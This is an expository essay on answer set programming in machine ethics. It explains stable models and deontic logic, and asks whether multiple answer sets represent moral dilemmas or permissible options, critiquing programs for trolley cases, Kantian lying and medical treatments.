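# Multiple Answer Sets as Representations of Moral Dilemmas and Permissible Options

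## Answer sets, duties and moral dilemmas

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and general-purpose software, called a solver, works out what follows. A program can have no solution, one, or several. Each solution is called an answer set (the older term is stable model) and is a consistent set of statements that satisfies all the program's rules and in which the rules support every statement. Research on stable models started in the late 1980s, and Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, dates the programming method to 1999. The method is typically used for search problems, such as seating dinner guests so that people who dislike each other sit apart.

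Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build moral considerations into machines, also use answer set programming to write down duties. The meaning of a solution is much less clear for duties than for a seating plan. If a program about a lifeguard has two answer sets, these might be two acts she is free to choose between, two sides of a conflict she cannot escape, or two rulings that some authority has yet to decide between. The solver prints the same kind of list in each case. To judge between these readings, one needs to know how answer sets come about and what philosophers mean by a dilemma.

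### Facts, rules and two kinds of negation

A rule has a head and a body, separated by the symbol `:-`, which means "if". A rule without a body is called a fact.

```
swimmer(ann).
swimmer(ben).
in_danger(X) :- swimmer(X), not safe(X).
```

The comma means "and", and the capital X is a variable, so the last line applies to both Ann and Ben. Nothing in the program implies that anyone is safe, so the solver derives `in_danger(ann)` and `in_danger(ben)`. If the programmer adds the fact `safe(ben)`, the solver no longer derives `in_danger(ben)`. This can't happen in classical logic, where new premises never remove a conclusion. Logics in which they can are called nonmonotonic.

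The word `not` is default negation, and it means "there is no support for this statement". Strong negation, written `-`, means "this statement is false", and the program has to derive that like anything else. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added strong negation to the language. The standard illustration comes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, and Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, retell it. An agent at a railway crossing could follow either of these rules:

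```
walk :- not train.
walk :- -train.
```

With the rule `walk :- not train`, an agent crosses the tracks whenever it has no evidence of a train, even if it never looked. With `walk :- -train`, which uses strong negation, it crosses only if it can derive that no train is coming. A statement can therefore be true, false or unknown. No answer set contains both a statement and its strong negation, and a program whose rules force both has no answer set.

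Programs that describe options usually start with a choice rule, which puts the options in braces. Suppose a lifeguard sees that Ann and Ben are both in trouble:

```
{save(ann); save(ben)}.
```

On its own this line has four answer sets: she saves nobody, only Ann, only Ben, or both. A hard constraint is a rule without a head, and it discards every answer set that satisfies its body. Two of them cut the list down:

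```
:- save(ann), save(ben).
:- not save(ann), not save(ben).
```

The upper constraint removes the answer set in which she saves both, because she can reach only one. The lower constraint removes the answer set in which she saves neither. That leaves `{save(ann)}` and `{save(ben)}`. Programmers can do the same in one line by putting bounds on the choice rule, `1 {save(ann); save(ben)} 1`, which means "at least one and at most one".

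These two constraints have the same form, but one describes a physical limit and the other a norm, which people can break. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) treats the possibility of violation as the main difference between norms and other constraints, and therefore writes norms as weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. A program with only hard constraints cannot represent a lifeguard who wrongly stands by, because it rules out every answer set in which she does.

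### How to check an answer set by hand

The exact definition goes back to 1988, when Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, introduced a test that needs no more than pencil and paper. Take a program without variables and guess a set M of statements. Then simplify the program on the assumption that M is right:

1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some statement a in M.
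2. Delete the remaining `not` expressions from the bodies of the other rules.

The simplified program is the reduct. It contains no default negation, so it has a single smallest set of consequences, which one finds by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If that set is M again, M is an answer set. The guess has then rebuilt itself from the rules, which is the precise sense in which the rules support every statement in it. (For strong negation, one treats `-a` as a separate statement and throws out any M that contains both `a` and `-a`. Hard constraints come last and remove whatever violates them.)

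The classic example has two rules:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

Start with the guess {p}. The rule for q contains `not p`, and p is in the guess, so that rule goes. The rule for p contains `not q`, and q is not in the guess, so the rule stays but loses its condition and becomes the bare fact `p`. The consequences are {p}, which matches. The other three guesses take just as little work:

| Guess M | Reduct | Consequences | Answer set? |
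|---|---|---|---|
| {} | `p.` `q.` | {p, q} | no |
| {p} | `p.` | {p} | yes |
| {q} | `q.` | {q} | yes |
| {p, q} | no rules left | {} | no |

So the program has exactly two answer sets, {p} and {q}. Lifschitz recounts that before choice rules existed, programmers used pairs of rules like this one whenever they wanted several solutions.

Without the rule for q, only `p :- not q` remains, and the program has a single answer set, {p}. The set {q} is not an answer set because its reduct is empty, so q cannot be derived. In classical logic, the rule is equivalent to "p or q", which is symmetric in p and q. The answer set reading is not symmetric, because the program has a rule that can produce p but none that can produce q.

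A program with no answer set can be even shorter:

```
p :- not p.
```

If p is not in the guess, the reduct contains the fact `p`, so the guess should have included p. If p is in the guess, the reduct is empty, so nothing supports p. The program therefore has no answer set.

In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz held that their semantics did not apply to either `p :- not p` or the two-rule program. They wanted one canonical model per program, and they remarked that the symmetry between p and q makes it hard to find a reasonable way to select one. Later researchers dropped the demand for uniqueness. Lifschitz now compares programs with many stable models or none to equations with many roots or none. This comparison suits search problems, where any root is acceptable, but it doesn't explain what two roots mean when the unknown is what a person ought to do. The interpretations in the technical literature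 aren't moral either. Gelfond and Lifschitz described a stable model in 1988 as a set of beliefs a rational agent might hold, and Eiter and colleagues describe it as a possible world or a solution to a problem.

The two usual ways to draw conclusions from a program with several answer sets are brave and cautious reasoning. A statement is a brave consequence if it holds in at least one answer set, and a cautious consequence if it holds in all of them. In the two-rule program, p and q are both brave consequences and neither is a cautious one, but "p or q" is a cautious consequence because it holds in every answer set. Eiter and colleagues point out that both methods lose information because they merge several scenarios into one. This can be misleading. In the lifeguard program, `save(ann)` and `save(ben)` are both brave consequences, but no answer set contains both.

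If a program has no answer set, every statement is a cautious consequence, since no answer set lacks it, and no statement is a brave consequence.

### Obligations, permissions and dilemmas

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and related notions. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, defines the other basic notions in terms of obligation, where O(a) means "a is obligatory". An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, F(a) = O(¬a), and permitted if its omission is not obligatory, P(a) = ¬O(¬a). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) opens with a much longer list of terms, of which the most important here is "optional", for an act that is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

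Standard deontic logic has a single operator for permission, but there are two things one might want it to mean. An act is weakly permitted if no prohibition of it can be derived. It is strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it. In a program the difference is easy to see:

```
permitted(X) :- act(X), not forbidden(X).
permitted(wear(red)).
```

The upper line weakly permits every act that the program does not forbid. The lower line strongly permits one act, wearing a red cap. If a pool's rulebook does not mention whistling on duty, then whistling on duty is weakly but not strongly permitted. Weak permission is reliable only to the extent that the list of prohibitions is complete. The agent at the railway crossing has the same problem when it treats the absence of evidence as a signal to walk.

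The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent has a duty to do each of two acts and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes many familiar conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. The duty to return what one has borrowed conflicts with the duty to protect people from harm, but almost everyone agrees that the second overrides the first, so this is not a dilemma. The case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who has to choose between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, is harder, because people disagree about whether one of his duties overrides the other.

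The hardest cases are symmetrical. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. Her duties to save each child come from the same moral rule. Even a complete ranking of moral rules would not help her, because a rule cannot override itself.

Many philosophers deny that even cases like this are dilemmas. They hold that Sophie has one disjunctive duty, which is to save one child or the other. *Moral Dilemmas* supports this view with a less extreme example, in which two people are drowning and a bystander can save either but not both. Few would say the bystander acts wrongly, whichever person she saves. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes a general view that has the same result, in which a person's duty depends on the balance of all the moral reasons. If the reasons for one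 act are stronger, only that act is required, and if the reasons are equally strong, the duty is to do one or the other.

Another encyclopedia article, also called *Moral Dilemmas*, discusses a related objection that if neither duty overrides the other, the agent may choose either, so there is no dilemma. The article's reply depends on the meaning of "permitted". If an act is impermissible only when it violates an overriding duty, then both acts are permitted, but the agent still faces two duties of which neither overrides the other, which is all that the definition of a dilemma requires. If an act is impermissible whenever it violates a duty that nothing overrides, then neither act is permitted. Anyone who writes a rule for `permitted` in a program also chooses, knowingly or not, a definition that determines whether both acts or neither are permitted in such a conflict.

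### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic cannot accommodate dilemmas. Let a stand for "the lifeguard saves Ann" and b for "the lifeguard saves Ben", and suppose that both are obligatory. Deontic logicians usually accept a principle of inheritance: if doing one thing entails another, and the one is obligatory, so is the other. Saving Ben entails not saving Ann, so from O(b) we get O(¬a). After that, the derivation that Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, gives for any pair of contradictory obligations takes four lines:

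1. O(a), the duty to save Ann.
2. O(¬a), which follows from the duty to save Ben.
3. O(a ∧ ¬a), from lines 1 and 2, because two obligations add up to an obligation to do both.
4. O(q), from line 3 by inheritance, because a contradiction entails every statement q.

Here q can be any statement, such as "the lifeguard goes home" or "the lifeguard pushes Ann under". This is called deontic explosion. Wright's derivation uses a version of the logic without the axiom that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Keeping the axiom doesn't help, because O(a) then implies that O(¬a) is false. Lines 1 and 2 therefore already contradict each other, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

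The principle that "ought" implies "can" creates a separate problem for believers in moral dilemmas. If the lifeguard's two duties add up, she ought to save both swimmers, and if "ought" implies "can", she is able to save both. Since she can't, believers in dilemmas have to give up one of these principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some have rejected "ought implies can" and others the principle that obligations add up.

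Wright reviews several attempts by logicians to repair the system. Paraconsistent logics stop a contradiction from implying everything, but most of them also block good arguments. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the war or do alternative service, and ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do alternative service, but most of these logics cannot derive it. Other repairs combine obligations only when the acts are jointly possible. Wright objects that all these repairs accept both conflicting obligations and merely limit what one may infer from them, when a conflict between duties should push someone to resolve it.

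Nonmonotonic formalisms looked more promising because they have default rules, which apply unless something blocks them. Wright illustrates this with a stock example in which birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, Tweety is a bird, and Chilly is a penguin. If all the rules are strict, the contradiction about Chilly leaves the program with no answer set, and so with no usable conclusion about Tweety either. If "birds fly" becomes a default rule, there is one answer set, in which Tweety flies and Chilly does not. If "penguins do not fly" also becomes a default rule, there are two answer sets, which disagree about Chilly but agree that Tweety flies, so the conflict stays confined to Chilly instead of causing an explosion. Default logic, an older formalism for such rules, works in much the same way. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) gives an example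 in which two default rules that block each other yield two extensions, the counterparts of answer sets.

Hatschka and colleagues give a more practical reason for moving to answer set programming. It lets rules have exceptions and has efficient software, while most deontic logics lack both. However, the protection against explosion comes from default rules, not from the programming language itself. If a programmer writes two clashing duties as strict rules, the program has no answer set, so every statement follows under cautious reasoning, which is another form of explosion.

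### The lifeguard and the cap

The lifeguard's case can now serve as a test. She has a duty to save Ann and a duty to save Ben, she can reach either but not both, and nothing about the two swimmers makes one duty stronger. If there are moral dilemmas at all, this has the form of one, and it is of the symmetrical kind. Compare a lifeguard who is getting ready for her shift and needs a cap. She may wear the red one or the blue one, and nobody minds which. The obvious programs for the two cases are one line each:

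```
1 {save(ann); save(ben)} 1.
```

```
1 {wear(red); wear(blue)} 1.
```

The lifeguard program and the cap program each have two answer sets, and each answer set contains one statement. In both programs, both statements are brave consequences and neither is a cautious one. Replacing `save(ann)` with `wear(red)` and `save(ben)` with `wear(blue)` turns the lifeguard program into the cap program. Apart from the names of the statements, both have the same answer sets as the program consisting of `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`.

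Morally, the cases are very different. Someone who believes in dilemmas will hold that the lifeguard who saves Ann has failed in a duty to Ben, and should feel regret or apologize to his family. Choosing one cap over the other breaches no duty. Someone who rejects dilemmas will be less worried by the resemblance between the programs, since on that view the lifeguard's duty is to save one swimmer or the other. But even they would want to distinguish a duty to save somebody from a free choice of cap.

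To distinguish the two cases by a program's output, the programmer has to encode the duties in a form that is visible in the answer sets. If the programs differ only in their vocabulary, neither the number of answer sets nor brave or cautious consequence can distinguish the cases. A programmer could add the facts `duty(save(ann))` and `duty(save(ben))`, and the solver would include them in its output. That would label the lifeguard's case as one that involves duties, but it would not show that the duties conflict, that neither overrides the other, or that she will breach one of them whatever she does.

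## Reading answer sets as permissible options

The cap program has an obvious reading: the lifeguard may wear either cap. Several programs in machine ethics apply the same reading to serious moral choices, using a method that programmers call generate and test. A choice rule generates the possible acts, hard constraints delete the ones that a norm forbids, and the programmer treats each surviving answer set as a permissible option. If the pool bans bare heads, the program for the cap becomes:

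```
1 {wear(red); wear(blue); wear(no_cap)} 1.
:- wear(no_cap).
```

The choice rule on its own has three answer sets, and the constraint eliminates the one with `wear(no_cap)`. The other two represent the lifeguard's permissible options. Both are permitted only in the weak sense that nothing prohibits them, so if the programmer forgets a prohibition, the program has an extra answer set that looks just like the legitimate ones.

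### Two options at the switch

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya apply this method to the trolley problem, a family of cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. In the bystander case, Hank is standing next to a switch. He can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man, or let the five die. The program's moral rule is the principle of double effect, which permits harm that is a foreseen side effect of bringing about a greater good but forbids harm that is the intended means to it.

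They wrote the program for their own system, ACORDA, which passes the search for stable models to an ordinary solver. In the notation used so far, it comes to this:

```
human(john).
on_side_track(john).
1 {throw_switch; watch} 1.
killed(1) :- throw_switch, human(X), on_side_track(X).
outcome(five_saved, unintended(N)) :- throw_switch, killed(N).
outcome(five_dead) :- watch.
intentional_killing :- outcome(five_saved, intended(N)).
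:- intentional_killing.
```

If Hank throws the switch, the solver derives `killed(1)` and `outcome(five_saved, unintended(1))`. If he watches, it derives `outcome(five_dead)`. Neither answer set contains `intentional_killing`, so the ban on intentional killing eliminates neither, and Hank has two permissible options. In the footbridge case, Ian can stop the trolley only by shoving a heavy man into its path. The program classifies that death as intended, so the ban eliminates the answer set in which Ian shoves the man, and watching is his only permissible option.

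Pereira and Saptawijaya then add a filter that runs after the solver has finished and discards the surviving answer sets with worse outcomes. Five deaths are worse than one, so the filter discards the answer set for watching and leaves only the one for throwing the switch.

Watching is permissible for Hank but not preferred, on the account Saptawijaya and Pereira give in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a later survey of this work. They write that the constraints leave answer sets with "only permissible actions", and that the filter picks the greater good from among them. They compare the constraints to quick emotional reactions against using people as means, and the filter to a slower weighing of welfare. The permissible options are therefore the ones in the answer sets before the filter is applied.

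An act can be missing from the filtered list for two different reasons. In the bystander case, watching is missing because it is worse. In another case, where Victor's switch would drop a man from a footbridge onto the track, throwing the switch is missing because the ban deletes it. Each final list contains a single act, so a user who saw only those lists would think Hank has to throw the switch, but the survey question the program was meant to match is only whether he may.

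The filter also has a built-in bias toward watching when the numbers are equal. It discards watching if more people would die that way than if Hank intervened, and otherwise discards intervening. With one person on each track, the filtered result is therefore that Hank should watch. Many people would say that he may do either, which matches the list before filtering, where both options appear.

### Did the program contain the verdict?

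Wright objects that Pereira and Saptawijaya tailored their programs to produce the results they wanted. In the bystander program, the rule for `five_saved` adds the label `unintended` whenever Hank throws the switch and somebody dies. The body of that rule doesn't represent what Hank intends or how the death contributes to saving the five. If the programmer had typed `intended` instead, the constraint would have ruled out the act. In Wright's view, the programmers applied the principle of double effect themselves, and the solver's output only reflects their decision.

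For the bystander case the objection holds, because the word that decides the verdict is in the rule and no premise leads to it.

The objection is weaker for the other cases. Their programs share two rules, which classify a killing as intentional if the thing that stops or slows the trolley is human and as not intentional if it is an inanimate object. These rules are a crude test of whether a death is a means. When Victor drops the man, the man's body stops the trolley. In a companion case, Walter's switch brings down a footbridge with a man on it, and the bridge stops the trolley. The two programs apply the same rules to different facts, so the solver does derive the different verdicts.

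Which acts remain permissible also depends on the choice of principle. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man. Double effect therefore rules out throwing the switch. Pereira and Saptawijaya also encode Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect, which allows a person to act because a harm will occur, but not in order to bring it about. They redefine `intentional_killing` to cover only shoving a man onto the track, which makes throwing the switch permissible. Public opinion does not settle whether it is permissible. Wright notes that 48% of the subjects in the underlying survey thought it was, though Pereira and Saptawijaya's table lists it simply as "impermissible".

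### Testing maxims instead of acts

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, uses generate and test for Immanuel Kant's ethics. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and Kant's categorical imperative allows only maxims that one could will everyone to follow. The example is a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. On the usual reading, which Wright disputes, Kant held that you must not lie even then. A shortened version of the program, with the obvious misprint discussed below corrected, is:

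```
person(i).
person(peter).
{maxim(i,truth); maxim(i,lie)} 1.
maxim(P,S) :- person(P), maxim(i,S).
untrust(P) :- maxim(P,lie).
trust(P) :- person(P), not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The choice rule lets me adopt at most one maxim. (Ganascia uses disjunctions between each maxim and its strong negation, plus a constraint against adopting both, which gives the same three candidates.) The next rule universalizes my maxim by giving it to everyone. The last two lines require a society with at least one person who can be trusted.

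| My maxim | Everyone's maxim | Whom one can trust | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | tell the truth | everyone | yes |
| lie | lie | nobody | no |
| none | none | everyone | yes |

The trust requirement removes lying, but it leaves two answer sets, and in one of them I have no maxim about answering at all. Ganascia's conclusion that one must tell the truth therefore needs another constraint. The paper has one in an earlier, Aristotelian program, whose description of the situation the Kantian program reuses. It deletes every answer set in which I do not respond to the question. In the shortened program it would be:

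```
:- not maxim(i,truth), not maxim(i,lie).
```

With this line, truth-telling becomes required by elimination, because the trust requirement excludes lying and the situation excludes silence. The demand for an answer is unrelated to universalization, and someone who could shut the door instead of answering would pass the test.

The misprint is in the rule for an ideal world, which the paper twice prints as `ideal_world :- not trust(P)`. This makes a world ideal if there is somebody one cannot trust. With P ranging over people, the rule reverses the result. The constraint deletes the answer sets with truth-telling and with no maxim, because they contain no untrustworthy person, and lying is the only maxim left. Ganascia clearly intends the opposite, since the text requires at least one person whom one may trust. This reading also fits Ganascia's remark that if Peter lies whenever the truth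 would lead to a murder, one will distrust Peter but can still trust others. Adding `maxim(peter,lie)` to the corrected program has exactly this effect.

The code that Wright quotes from Ganascia's journal article on the same subject, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, works differently. It states the maxim of lying as a fact, from which the solver derives `untrust` for everyone who adopts the maxim, and it has no rule for an ideal world. Distrust is again the bad result, which fits the corrected rule. But this code generates no alternatives and deletes nothing, so the reader has to reject a world without trust.

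Wright also complains that Ganascia turns Kant into a consequentialist. For Kant, a false promise fails the test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them, so the maxim defeats itself. In the program, the maxim of lying is consistent until a separate constraint prohibits its social consequences. A programmer could use the same structure to exclude any maxim whose general adoption would have an effect they dislike.

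### Counting options

Even when the constraints are right, the number of answer sets can differ from the number of options. Suppose the programmer adds a line to the cap program about whether the radio is on:

```
{radio_on}.
```

The program now has four answer sets, because each cap appears once with the radio and once without it, but the lifeguard still has only two caps to choose from. Ten independent lines of this kind would produce 2,048 answer sets. Only statements that the program leaves open multiply the answer sets; an additional fact just makes each one longer. Keeping only the statements about acts and merging the duplicates recovers the two options.

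Merging goes wrong when the additional statement matters to the choice. In one version of the footbridge case, either a man or a rock is next to Ian, and Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this with a pair of rules like `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`. The ban on intentional killing leaves three answer sets, in which Ian watches next to the man, watches next to the rock, or shoves the rock. Their filter removes the second, in which he watches although he could have shoved the rock.

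Two answer sets are left, but Ian does not have two options. He should watch if the man is there, and shove the rock if the rock is there. The answer sets describe different circumstances, which he does not control. To count his options, one has to group the answer sets by circumstance and count the different acts within each group.

### Why rules cannot compare answer sets

Pereira and Saptawijaya needed a filter outside the program because an ordinary rule applies within one answer set at a time. A programmer might try to prohibit watching with this constraint:

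```
:- watch, outcome(five_dead), throw_switch, killed(1).
```

A constraint that rules out answer sets containing both `watch` and `throw_switch` deletes nothing, since no answer set contains both. No constraint can compare one answer set with another, because the test for whether a set M is an answer set uses a reduct that depends only on the program and M. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, therefore write preferences as comparisons between two complete solutions, which their system makes after generating both.

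The alternative is to put all the options into the same answer set and attach each consequence to the act that would cause it:

```
deaths(throw_switch,1).
deaths(watch,5).
imp(A) :- deaths(A,N), deaths(B,M), M < N.
per(A) :- deaths(A,N), not imp(A).
```

This program has one answer set, which contains `imp(watch)` and `per(throw_switch)`. Neither act takes place in it. The facts describe what would happen if Hank chose either act, so a rule can compare the two.

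### Three treatments in one answer set

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, built a full system on this design. They criticized Pereira and Saptawijaya's approach for stating the moral status of particular acts instead of inferring it from causes and effects, so that each new case needs a new program. Their own system has four parts: one describes events, one traces their causes, one assigns value to events, and one labels acts as permissible or impermissible. Each option is a named simulation, and every statement about what happens in a simulation includes its name. The program has no choice rule, and a single answer set contains all the simulations.

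Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Thirty of its 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

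Berreby and colleagues judge the treatments by eight moral principles under each of two definitions of the good. Under the first, the good is helpfulness, so cures count in favor of a treatment, deaths count against it, and unchanged patients do not count. Under the second, the good is respect for the right to life, so every patient whom the treatment does not kill counts in its favor. The table lists the permissible treatments; all others are impermissible.

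| Principle | Forbids a treatment if | Permissible (helpfulness) | Permissible (right to life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely bad effects | it has bad consequences and no good ones | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another treatment's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits and costs | its total value is negative | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
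| Act utilitarianism | another treatment has a higher total | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | the general rule it falls under has a negative total | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of humanity | it affects people in a way that is not its aim | none | none |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, achieves good by means of bad, or has a negative total | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

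Under act utilitarianism, the permissible treatment changes with the definition of the good, even though the principle stays the same. With helpfulness, the totals are those in the last column of the treatment table, and Gamma has the highest. With the right to life, the total is survivors minus deaths, which gives Alpha 60 (80 − 20), Beta 50 (75 − 25) and Gamma 40 (70 − 30). Alpha is then the only permissible treatment, although it cures the fewest people.

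The double effect row shows an advantage over the bystander program. The programmer enters the causal fact that the deaths under Gamma make further cures possible, rather than entering directly that Gamma uses deaths as a means. A general rule then forbids any act with a bad effect that leads to a good one. The values and weights still contain moral assumptions, but they are in a separate part of the program, where a critic can find and replace them.

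Permission in this system is still weak, so an action can count as permissible merely because a prohibition failed to apply. An error in the published code shows the risk. The part of double effect that should exclude treatments with a negative total refers to a principle called `benefitsCosts`, but the program calls it `benCosts`, so the rule as printed never applies. Alpha would then count as permissible under double effect in the helpfulness version, contrary to the published result.

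### What happens in a tie

Berreby and colleagues distinguish principles that judge each act on its own from those that compare it with the alternatives. They hold that comparative principles "yield a unique permissible action", naming least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism. They then qualify this for rule utilitarianism, which permits either all or none of the acts under a given rule. In the medical case, it permits all three treatments.

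For the other two, the claim fails whenever there is a tie. Suppose that Beta cured 45 patients, killed 25 and left 30 unchanged. Its total under helpfulness would be 20, the same as Gamma's. The rule for act utilitarianism forbids an act only if another has a strictly higher total, so Beta and Gamma would both be permissible. Least bad consequence also uses a strict comparison, so it would permit both Alpha and Beta if each killed 20 patients. Both rules do guarantee at least one permissible act, because any finite list of totals has a highest total.

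The lifeguard's choice between Ann and Ben is such a tie. In the second design, her case looks like this:

```
saved(save(ann),1).
saved(save(ben),1).
saved(wait,0).
imp(A) :- saved(A,N), saved(B,M), N < M.
per(A) :- saved(A,N), not imp(A).
```

The program has only one answer set, but that set gives the lifeguard two permissible options. It contains `per(save(ann))`, `per(save(ben))` and `imp(wait)`, so the program can also represent waiting as the wrong choice. But it does not represent a duty to Ann that remains when the lifeguard saves Ben. A choice between two equally good caps would get the same two `per` labels.

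Two actions can tie because a moral theory permits both or because it forbids both. Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, label lies as permissible or impermissible under several moral theories. In their example, Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo lies twice about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. The first lie protects Ramon. The second happens to be true and gets Ramon killed. Strict deontology forbids both lies, while a version that allows lying to people who do not deserve the truth permits both. A consequentialist theory based on expected utility permits only the first.

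In Icard and colleagues' version of the consequentialist test, an act is permissible if its utility is higher than that of an alternative. If a lifeguard's only options are to rescue Ann or rescue Ben, and the two rescues have equal utility, neither is permissible under this test. Both are permissible under Berreby and colleagues' rule. The result depends on whether the programmer defines the better act as permitted, as in the first test, or the worse act as forbidden, as in the second.

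## Reading answer sets as conflicts between duties

Two acts can also tie because duties conflict. The answer sets then look more like the two sides of that conflict than like options. One example is a program in Ganascia's paper on lying, which is also the source of the Kantian program. Ganascia calls this example Aristotelian because its rule is to choose the least unjust of the available acts. An act is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some alternative. The case is again the murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Telling the truth leads to a murder. The worst consequence of lying is the lie itself, since the program treats every act as a consequence of itself.

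### Lying and murder without a ranking

Everything now depends on whether lying is worse than murder. Ganascia supposes only that both are bad, and writes each as worse than anything it isn't known to be better than. For one speaker with two possible answers, the program comes down to this:

```
option(truth).
option(lie).
worse(lie,murder) :- not better(lie,murder).
worse(murder,lie) :- not better(murder,lie).
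just(lie) :- worse(murder,lie), not unjust(lie).
unjust(lie) :- worse(lie,murder), not just(lie).
just(truth) :- worse(lie,murder), not unjust(truth).
unjust(truth) :- worse(murder,lie), not just(truth).
tell(A) :- option(A), not unjust(A).
:- tell(truth), tell(lie).
:- not tell(truth), not tell(lie).
```

No rule supports either `better` statement, so the solver derives that lying is worse than murder and that murder is worse than lying. That is a strange ranking, but it is how the program represents two evils that nobody has compared. The rules for `just` and `unjust` then form two copies of the pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p`, one for each answer, which gives four combinations:

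| Lying is | Telling the truth is | I tell | Survives the constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| just | just | both | no |
| just | unjust | the lie | yes |
| unjust | just | the truth | yes |
| unjust | unjust | neither | no |

Ganascia's full program includes more people and acts, so it has more answer sets, but they split in the same way, with half containing the truth and half the lie. Ganascia remarks that the framework offers no way to choose between them.

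Unlike the two caps, each of the two surviving answer sets contains a verdict on both acts, and the verdicts are opposed. In one, lying is just and telling the truth is unjust, and in the other it is the reverse. The constraints delete two other possible verdicts, that either answer would do and that both would be wrong, because I have to give exactly one answer, a requirement that has nothing to do with justice.

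To get rid of the truth-telling half, Ganascia adds a preference:

```
better(lie,murder).
```

The solver can no longer derive `worse(lie,murder)`, so it also cannot derive `unjust(lie)` or `just(truth)`, which both depended on it. Only one answer set remains, in which lying is just, telling the truth is unjust, and the agent lies. Ganascia admits that the programmer has to state this preference "without any justification", and turns to Kant to look for a formal test that would justify it.

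Another program in the paper follows Benjamin Constant, who objected to Kant that one owes the truth only to people who deserve it. It replaces the notion of a just act with a rule and an exception:

```
tell(truth) :- not undeserving.
tell(lie) :- undeserving.
undeserving :- worse(murder,lie).
```

With the same unranked values as before, this program has only answer sets in which I lie. Ganascia points out that nobody had to specify that a lie is better than a denunciation. No `better` fact states this preference, but the last rule encodes it. The rule checks whether murder is worse than lying but not whether lying is worse than murder, although the solver derives both.

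### Two defaults that block each other

The split in the Aristotelian program has a well-known counterpart in default logic, the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, writes each generalization as a default with three parts: if someone is a Quaker, and it is consistent to suppose that they are a pacifist, conclude that they are. An answer set program can express the consistency check with both kinds of negation:

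```
quaker(nixon).
republican(nixon).
pacifist(X) :- quaker(X), not -pacifist(X).
-pacifist(X) :- republican(X), not pacifist(X).
```

The Nixon example has two answer sets, which correspond to two extensions in default logic. Nixon is a pacifist in one and not in the other. In default logic, brave reasoning is called credulous and cautious reasoning is called skeptical. A credulous reasoner may accept either conclusion about Nixon, while a skeptical reasoner accepts neither.

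Doerpmund objects that credulous reasoners could pick the extension containing whatever they already wanted to infer. But skeptical reasoning can block even a very likely conclusion. If a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and there is a default for each ticket that it will lose, then there are a million extensions, each with a different winner. No ticket loses in all of them, so a skeptical reasoner cannot conclude that ticket 4711 will lose, although the chance of being wrong is one in a million.

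Both objections concern beliefs. Nixon either was or was not a pacifist, so one of the extensions must contain a falsehood. Conflicting duties are different, because the lifeguard arguably has both.

### Two definitions of "ought"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that standard deontic logic was wrong to rule out irresolvable moral conflicts, and sketched an alternative. It starts from the imperatives in force, such as "save Ann" and "save Ben". The score of a possible outcome is the set of imperatives it fulfils. A statement ought to be true if it is true in some outcome whose score is not a subset of the score of any outcome where it is false.

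The lifeguard's choice has three possible outcomes. If she saves Ann, the score is {Ann}; if she saves Ben, it is {Ben}; and if she stands by, it is the empty set. The set {Ann} is not a subset of {Ben} or of the empty set, so she ought to save Ann. By the same reasoning, she ought to save Ben. She has no duty to save both, because no outcome includes both rescues.

The definition also yields the right conclusion about Smith, which most paraconsistent logics do not. He can satisfy both of his imperatives in a single outcome, where he does alternative service, so he ought to do alternative service.

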